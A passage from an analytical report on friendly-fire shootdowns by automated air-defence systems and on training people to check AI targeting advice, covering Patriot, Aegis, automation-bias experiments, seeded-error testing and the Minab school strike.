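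On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their carrier. The sequence below combines Hawley's account with the Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre. There was no missile.
2. The command centre also marked the track as a missile.
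3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected it too and concluded that it was the target.
4. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
5. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would engage the target. Two missiles were launched.
6. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, looked for a ballistic missile and found an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

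According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the director could have ordered it unintentionally, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft.

The second battery's report was poor confirmation, though it made everyone more confident. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the fault itself caused the batteries to agree. As in the false alarm of 1979, the operators needed to know whether their sources could fail together.

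An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A board's recommendation does not bind commanders, and Central Command said in December 2004 that it would discipline nobody.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but largely removed the missile defence, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

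### Two of eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. It judged eight successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot also engaged the Tornado and the F/A-18, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were of friendly aircraft.

Other accounts differ slightly. Hawley's 2017 paper describes all eleven engagements as ballistic missile engagements, although the Tornado was labelled as a different kind of missile. Ding counts twelve engagements, three of them friendly fire, because he includes an American F-16 whose pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to him. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so eleven is the better total.

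The 18 per cent looks less damning given how many aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The board estimated that the batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were four million, two fatal errors would mean a failure rate of one in two million. As with warnings of nuclear attack, real targets were so rare that even a few errors made up a large share of the total.

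The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but not a month with only nine enemy missiles and so many flights. It recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF equipment. That equipment had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

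### Why the crews trusted the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. The laboratory experiments on fatigue and attention suggest that people cannot stay vigilant in these conditions for long. Hawley agrees, and thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

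Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for errors. The Army then taught the operators to expect few errors. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 working paper, and he says an investigator later told him that it predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. He is therefore not a neutral judge, but the British inquiry independently made the same criticism of the training.

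According to Hawley, the Army also gave Patriot operators less training after 1991 and filled crews with less experienced people. It concentrated on getting them certified and into the duty rotation. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on rote drills and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

A drill in which the right answer is always to fire can measure how fast a crew fires, but it cannot test whether the crew would hold fire when it should. A missile crew can check a launch order against a code, but a Patriot crew has no code to confirm that a target labelled hostile is hostile.

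High turnover would have limited the benefit of even good training. According to Armed Forces Journal, becoming a competent operator takes several years of full-time work. The Army's personnel system often moved people on before then, and two wars made the turnover worse. A battery could therefore have a full set of certified operators but almost nobody with enough experience to recognise when the computer might be wrong.

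To show that better training was possible, Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School to build a course in which expert operators coached members of a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice, repeated work on specific weaknesses with feedback. The article reports good results on every measure but gives no figures. Afterwards, units could buy the stand-alone training equipment, but the Army did little to change how instructors taught, which the team considered more important.

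### What the Army changed

The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but avoids the ambiguous order to take them off standby. Patriot's chain of command gained more oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong.

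In January 2017, he also found that much had not changed. Courses were not much longer, and crews still left their posts before they became proficient. In tests of new software, operators still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Years earlier, the Pentagon's head of operational testing had reported that Patriot by then needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

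Weapon Safe is a clear improvement, but a consent button only helps if the operator can tell a false target from a real one. Faced with the nine missiles and two aircraft of 2003, an operator who refused one engagement in five at random would, on average, spare 0.4 aircraft and let 1.8 missiles through. An operator who refused half the false targets and only 2 per cent of the real ones would spare one aircraft and let 0.18 missiles through. The second operator is better at telling targets apart, a skill the Army could measure by mixing false tracks with real ones in exercises and recording how often operators engage false targets or refuse real ones.

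A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, so requiring consent every time would also be a mistake. Hawley accepts that automatic mode is necessary for such attacks. Commanders should choose the mode by comparing the expected number of missiles with the number of friendly aircraft nearby, and make sure that everyone who can give an order knows which mode is on.

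### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against air attack, as Patriot defends ground forces. Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems divide the work between crew and machine in much the same way, though Aegis lets a crew automate identification in smaller pieces.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Human identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
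| Computer identifies the track | One automatic identification mode | Separate rules for IFF queries, for assigning identities and for removing false tracks |
| Computer picks threats, human fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Computer fires unless a human stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

Some argue that the Army organised its crews to favour the machine's judgement and the Navy to favour the human's. Several qualified sailors help identify aircraft on an Aegis ship, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material describes learning the system as a never-ending process and warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) may malfunction.

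The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it first appears. The training manual dates from 1991, so it reveals little about how the Navy trains or certifies crews today. It also tells sailors to assume an aircraft is hostile if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF reply, which is nearly the same assumption the Patriot crew made about the Tornado.

The Navy's approach had already failed once, on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner appeared on its radar. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly recorded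 that it was climbing. The Vincennes fired two missiles about four minutes after the aircraft first appeared.

Official investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. One common explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation. The Navy later funded a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, on how combat teams share information and correct each other when time is short.

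Ding thinks the display deserves more of the blame. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, recalls arguing fiercely with his boss for an indicator of the change in altitude, and losing. The missing indicator was a real weakness, though the account of the dispute rests on Jaffe's memory alone.

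Another possible cause is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. Some sailors may instead have mistaken the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude. In either case, a crew trained to think critically could have questioned the report, but a clearer display would have made the mistake much less likely.

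Testing had not prepared the crews for this. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO reported that crews in Aegis tests could predict roughly when a threat would come, where it would come from and what kind it would be. The auditors had done their interviews before the shootdown, so the criticism was not hindsight.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18, and much of what had gone wrong with the Tornado went wrong again. Gettysburg was directing air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea. On 21 December the group attacked targets of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation in detail.

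In the early hours of 22 December, local time, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were approaching the carrier to land. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship fired at both jets within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. The first jet's two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, and everyone survived.

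Several of the ship's sources of information had failed. Its IFF had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

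The Gettysburg's crew and the rest of the group were also poorly prepared to work together. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days earlier. Its crew took no part in planning the attack on the Houthis. The captain was surprised to learn that commanders had switched strike aircraft to defending the ships, which changed what he should expect to see in the air. During the shooting, the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

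U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague, even a superior, is making a mistake. The problem resembles a missile deputy's deference to a more experienced commander, except that more people on the cruiser could have objected.

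The investigators treated firing as the captain's decision and judged it "neither responsible nor prudent". They said that he had little awareness of what was happening around him, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy replaced him a little over a month later. It did not release the names of the others involved or say how any of them were punished.

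The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships with Aegis. It told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the system since the shootdown and had started 15 training initiatives. This was a sensible response to mixed causes, but the spending and the number of initiatives do not show whether a crew would now notice a failed IFF or challenge a captain who was about to fire.

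Three American F-15E fighters were reportedly lost to friendly fire in March 2026. These losses are relevant to supervising automated air defences only if the crew of such a system fired. A fighter pilot who mistakes another aircraft for an enemy has different information and training from an air-defence crew, so the remedies would differ.

### Crew error or design error

Ding argues that inquiries focus too much on the last few minutes before an accident and neglect the years of development that preceded it. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. Contractors have usually developed military software through a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. By the time operators try it, changes are expensive. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot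 control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army gave soldiers the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

Hawley criticises the same process in his own paper, so he and Ding mainly disagree about how much difference better crews would make. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot operators would have substantially reduced the risk, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer. The 2003 cases suggest otherwise. The British inquiry thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a tactical director who remembered that his batteries were in automatic mode would not have brought the launchers to ready.

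Each of the four shootdowns had plausible remedies of both kinds.

| Shootdown | Change to equipment | Change to training or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending | Have a second person check the altitude before firing |
| Tornado, 2003 | Narrow the computer's missile criteria, and warn pilots when IFF fails | Practise with false alarms as well as real threats |
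| F/A-18, 2003 | Separate preparing a launcher from permitting it to fire | State the engagement mode before any order to the launchers |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Repair IFF and show clearly when it has failed | Train the cruiser with its carrier group, and rehearse challenges to the captain |

Changes to equipment deserve priority where possible, because they work on every shift and remain in place when operators change jobs. But designers will not foresee every fault, and operators have to deal with the ones they miss. Ding's one example of software that operators helped to shape is a flight-scheduling tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift. It worked well, and engineers repaired it within hours during the operation, but it did not choose targets.

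These cases also leave out the occasions when an operator correctly overruled the computer, which rarely lead to a public inquiry. Without them, nobody can calculate how much human supervision reduces friendly fire. The Army and Navy could record every rejected target and later check whether the operator was right.

Reading out a short list of the system's known faults at every change of watch would be inexpensive and would not have to wait for that evidence or for new software. Operators would then at least know which labels to doubt. Testers had found before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. On the Gettysburg, sailors knew that IFF kept failing, but the information did not reach the people on watch.

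## Training people to check AI advice

Staff who plan air strikes may have to question a whole list of targets, whereas an air-defence crew has to question the label a computer gives one aircraft. An AI decision-support system searches images, intelligence reports and databases, then recommends what to attack or how. A person accepts or rejects each recommendation, and so is formally in the loop, but may have no real chance of catching a mistake.

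### How a human check becomes empty

One cause is the volume of recommendations. Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) quotes an estimate that Gospel, an Israeli system, recommends targets at least 50 times faster than human analysts. Suppose a team used to spend 30 minutes checking each target. If targets arrive 50 times faster and the team stays the same size, it has 36 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a recommendation but not to look for reasons to reject it.

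AI also lets a military do targeting work with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI system called Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller team is cheaper and quicker, but fewer people have the chance to recognise a building or question a date.

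Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs information from outside the system. If the screen labels a building a barracks and every supporting document traces back to the same database entry, rereading the documents only confirms that the software copied the entry correctly. The command posts had the same problem in the false alarm of 1979.

Delaying a strike also tends to be harder on the reviewer than approving it. A reviewer who holds up a target has to explain why to a waiting commander, while one who approves a wrong target may never find out if nobody checks what the missile hit.

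AI could in principle free people to think harder about difficult cases. But Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that relieving people of mental work also encourages them to hand over their judgement. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

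### Why agreement with the machine measures nothing

A commander who judges reviewers by how often they are right could give a high score to one who checks nothing. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without looking is right 95 per cent of the time. The table compares this reviewer with two others, each of whom rejects 100 recommendations.

| | Approves everything | Rejects 100 at random | Checks carefully |
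|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations approved | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 95 | 60 |
| Decisions that are correct | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement with the machine | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The careful reviewer prevents 40 of the 50 mistakes but scores lower than the one who prevents none. Agreement with the machine is no better a measure, because the careful reviewer and the one who rejects at random both agree with it 90 per cent of the time. A low rejection rate may mean that the system is very good or that nobody is checking its advice.

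Two numbers are more informative: the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects (80 per cent for the careful one) and the share of right recommendations rejected by mistake (about 6 per cent). Calculating either requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In war, people often learn this only months later, if at all.

### The aircraft experiments

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the recommendations. The largest such experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), took place in 2022, before AI chatbots were in wide use, and is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own country's planes or an adversary's.

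Participants learned to compare features such as the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer they usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

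People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

One weakness of that interpretation is that much of the switching may have been sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser they have been told is well trained. The measure also counts all changes of answer, including those from wrong to right.

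Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

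These percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and AI background. They estimated that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

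The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably a misleading measure of distrust in algorithms. The paper describes its analysis as limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But the cadets completed 2,360 rounds, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, and half of those, about 520, would have been easier ones. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to count a cadet who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice. The researchers also accept that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

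The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may have helped. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did. To show that the teaching worked, researchers would have to teach some cadets before others and compare the two groups.

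The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. This suggests that the cadets were at least trying to calibrate their trust, relying on a system when it was likely to be right and doubting it when it was not. The younger members of the public responded much less to the description.

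### Evidence from military personnel

Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study in which researchers gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. In two experiments, they found strong evidence that people were too reluctant to follow the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). When the system explained its recommendations, people were less reluctant and considered the advice more thoughtfully.

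This is the most relevant evidence so far, because the people and the task are both close to the real ones. It also contradicts the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever the machine recommends. However, hesitating before a strike that could kill many civilians may be good judgement, even if the recommendation is technically correct. Rejecting a recommendation is also probably easier in an experiment than in a busy headquarters, because participants know that researchers are watching them and that nobody will blame them for delaying an operation.

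Tests of explanations need to measure both whether people accept correct recommendations and whether they reject wrong ones. Explanations that make people accept more of both reduce unwarranted distrust but increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

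Researchers have mostly asked more senior officers about their trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers can help designers predict which systems officers will be willing to use. But an officer's stated attitude toward AI doesn't show how carefully he would check its advice or whether he would catch its mistakes.

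Trainers therefore can't assume that their staff trust AI too much or too little. They have to measure how often staff accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, in their own unit and with the system it uses. Disregarding correct information can also be deadly, as when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner while their computer was correctly recording that it was climbing.

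None of the aircraft experiments tested what happens when the system gives no advice. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system gave no alert. In the experiments, people always received advice when they had the chance to change their answer, so they could only make errors of commission.

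### Does AI help make people worse without it?

Using AI may also weaken the skill a person needs to check it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The doctors used it for some examinations but not for others.

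The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The detection rate therefore fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or large.

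The study is a serious warning, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI. Doctors may have been busier, for example, or may have chosen to use AI for certain kinds of patient.

In weapons work, the study is most relevant to people who search images, such as analysts looking for vehicles or buildings. Like the doctors, they look for something small in a large picture while software draws their attention to parts of it. They could stop searching the rest of the picture and get worse at searching within months. The study is much less relevant to a missile crew comparing codes, who follow a written procedure without software suggesting the answer.

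Weapons crews could also lose more skill than the doctors did, because the doctors still examined some patients without AI, while a targeting staff might go a year without building a target list by hand. If an enemy then jammed or damaged the system, everyone would have to work unaided at the same time. However, the doctors had no special training to preserve their skills, and a military unit could schedule it.

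The Polish study did not test whether doctors became worse at rejecting the software's mistakes. That seems likely, since a person who can no longer find a growth unaided has little basis for disagreeing with the software about one, but a study would need to test it.

### Teaching the faults and practising without AI

A course on how a system fails should cover specific faults, such as an outdated database for some regions or a tendency to confuse two kinds of vehicle in snow. Knowing these faults helps an analyst decide which recommendations to doubt, while a general lesson that "AI makes mistakes" does not. The Army's failure to tell Patriot crews about a known fault shows how much leaving out such a lesson can matter.

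The evidence for such teaching is indirect, since neither the nine-country study nor the cadet study tested a course. In the nine-country study, people with the most AI background relied on the AI least, and the cadets, who knew more than the public, followed fewer wrong recommendations. The nine-country results also suggest that a one-hour introduction focused mainly on what the system can do might be worse than no course, if people with a little knowledge rely on AI more than people with none.

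Regular practice without AI maintains people's ability to form an independent opinion, and it shows a unit how well they would do if the system failed. The research on skill decay strongly supports practice in general. But the Polish study suggests that some unaided work is not enough on its own, because the doctors who got worse were still doing it. Whether practice helps may depend on feedback. Analysts who search images by hand can improve if they then learn what was really there, but without that they may only repeat old mistakes.

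Practice without AI is also slower, so commanders will be tempted to drop it when they are busy. A fixed monthly session with recorded scores would be harder to neglect than a general instruction to keep skills fresh.

### Judging first and having enough time

A reviewer could also record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. This removes the temptation to look only for evidence that supports it. A supervisor can also see how often the reviewer and the AI disagreed at first, and whether the reviewer then changed their judgement.

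The aircraft experiments used this order, with participants answering before they saw the advice. Cadets still followed wrong advice in about 8 per cent of the rounds where they received it. So making a first judgement does not remove automation bias, even in a group that resists it fairly well. The experiments cannot show how much the order helped, because nobody saw the advice first. Answering first may also make people stick to their own mistakes.

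Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation takes about as long as doing the job without AI, so requiring it every time would defeat the purpose of a system that is 50 times faster. A unit could instead require it for a random sample, perhaps one recommendation in 20, and for every target near a school, hospital or housing. Reviewers should also work from a different source where they can, because an analyst who forms a first opinion from the same database as the AI will usually repeat its error.

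A minimum review time is easier to enforce, since the software can keep the approval button locked until the time has passed. The evidence for it is weak. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But in those rounds the researchers both increased the time pressure and hid more of the aircraft, so the increase may have had little to do with time. People may also not use the required time to check the advice.

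Limiting how many recommendations each person receives would be better. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 72 in a 12-hour shift, and 1,000 targets need about 14 people working a full shift. A commander with only two reviewers then knows he must approve fewer targets, find more staff or accept that most checks will be nominal. Someone defending a ship against incoming missiles can't work this way, but a staff preparing an attack over several weeks usually can.

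### Seeded errors

A supervisor can plant mistakes to find out whether people are catching them, which none of these methods shows. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A targeting unit could similarly put a few false recommendations into its normal work.

Suppose a reviewer catches all of 30 seeded errors. The formula used earlier for false alarms puts the upper limit on the true miss rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at

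1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 per cent

A reviewer with a perfect score might still miss almost one error in ten. To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 errors in a row. If the reviewer misses one, the total needed rises to about 470.

If a supervisor plants five errors in every 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer has to work through 60,000 to produce 300 results. Planting more would be faster, but the disk experiment on vigilance suggests that people find more errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate how well reviewers perform on an ordinary day. Pooling the results of ten reviewers cuts the time to a tenth, but it measures the team's average and can hide one person who approves everything.

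The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A target in the middle of the sea is easy to reject. A convincing test would use mistakes that have happened, such as an outdated record that lists a clinic as the military building it used to be. Supervisors should also plant difficult but correct recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

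Seeding errors may train people as well as test them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Planted errors would make a very reliable system seem slightly less reliable, which might keep reviewers alert. The reviewed studies did not use planted errors in weapons work, so a unit would have to test the idea on its own staff.

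A false target planted to test reviewers could reach a weapon. The software should give each planted target a hidden mark that a later system recognises and blocks, and a named person should confirm that all of the targets have been removed. Units that cannot guarantee this should plant errors only in training copies, even though reviewers will then know they are being tested.

Supervisors should not use the scores to rank people for promotion, because targeting staff may then warn each other about planted errors, much as missile officers at Malmstrom shared exam answers.

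Some AI work is now too fast for a person to check by repeating it. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the US Army's cyber command, says an AI agent there did in two days what took a support analyst six months. Ceder reports in Military Times that humans currently supervise all the agents' work and that a board decides which tasks an agent may later do without human approval. If errors were deliberately seeded in the agents' work, the board could measure how many the human supervisors catch before deciding whether to remove their check.

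### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry.

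According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

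Staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources for commanders. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

The officials said that Maven let staff do in several minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Those minutes cover preparing lists and judging how well the targets fit the operation's aims. Lawyers, commanders and others traditionally review targets as well, and the officials did not say how long any of them looked at the school, so the figure does not show that someone approved it in a few minutes. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets would not show the time spent on each one either, since several people work on targets at once and can start before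 the attack.

Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets suggested by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues now consider that claim probably incorrect, and they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

No American specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the target at Minab. The Pentagon had cut most of its teams of these specialists by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

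### What part did AI play?

The officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence, a rushed schedule and the staff cuts. They said that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, although it is not clear why. If they did, those people made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Nothing published so far shows that the software chose the school on its own, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when.

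The original mistake was in human records. A staff that spent hours on the list but used the same database could have chosen the same target. AI may still have made the mistake harder to catch, by letting people finish before anyone looked at a recent image or by making an old record look trustworthy. The officials' account makes this plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much difference AI made. The many press reports add little confirmation, since several repeat the same Bloomberg investigation.

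The case does help in choosing between remedies. Extra time with the Maven screen would have achieved little if every item on it came from the old record. Someone needed to check a current satellite image to see what the building was now used for. A first judgement from that image would probably have exposed the problem, and so might a rule requiring a person to confirm each target's current use from a source other than the database before it goes forward. Seeded errors could have warned commanders of the weakness beforehand, for example if a supervisor had planted 30 outdated records and the staff had approved most of them.

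After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some anomalies. The functions are useful because software can compare thousands of records with recent images without getting tired. But they also make the earlier expectation partly true, so staff may now be even more likely to trust a target when Maven raises no flag. Central Command should tell staff which kinds of errors the new functions look for, and keep testing whether people catch the rest.

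The full report could settle some of these questions, but its release has been delayed repeatedly. The military also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to hold the full report until after the elections at the earliest, while draft bills in both houses of Congress would force them to hand it over. To be useful for training, the report would have to show who reviewed the school, how long each person spent on it, which images they opened, and how many of the other recommended targets they rejected.

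## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

American commanders have adopted AI much faster for conventional targeting than for nuclear command. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Because of secrecy, the public record may lag behind practice.

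Automation in nuclear command is much older than modern AI. By the 1970s, satellite software could pick out the heat of missile engines from the background. Engineers wrote the rules for those early systems. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples, so even its designers may be unable to explain why it raised an alarm.

### In use, planned or alleged

| Function | Public status in late 2026 | Work that software takes over | What the officer has to check | Skill to practise without AI |
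|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Adoption in nuclear systems under way | Searching network traffic for intruders | Whether a blocked device was really hostile | Working over voice lines and backup radios |
| Intelligence analysis | In use for conventional operations | Searching images and reports | The age and origin of the evidence | Searching images unaided |
| Early warning | Experiments in missile defence | Combining sensor data and filtering out false alarms | What each sensor shows separately | Judging raw data and calling sensor sites |
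| Planning | In use for conventional operations, proposed for nuclear ones | Comparing options and predicting reactions | Assumptions and missing options | Building a simple plan by hand |
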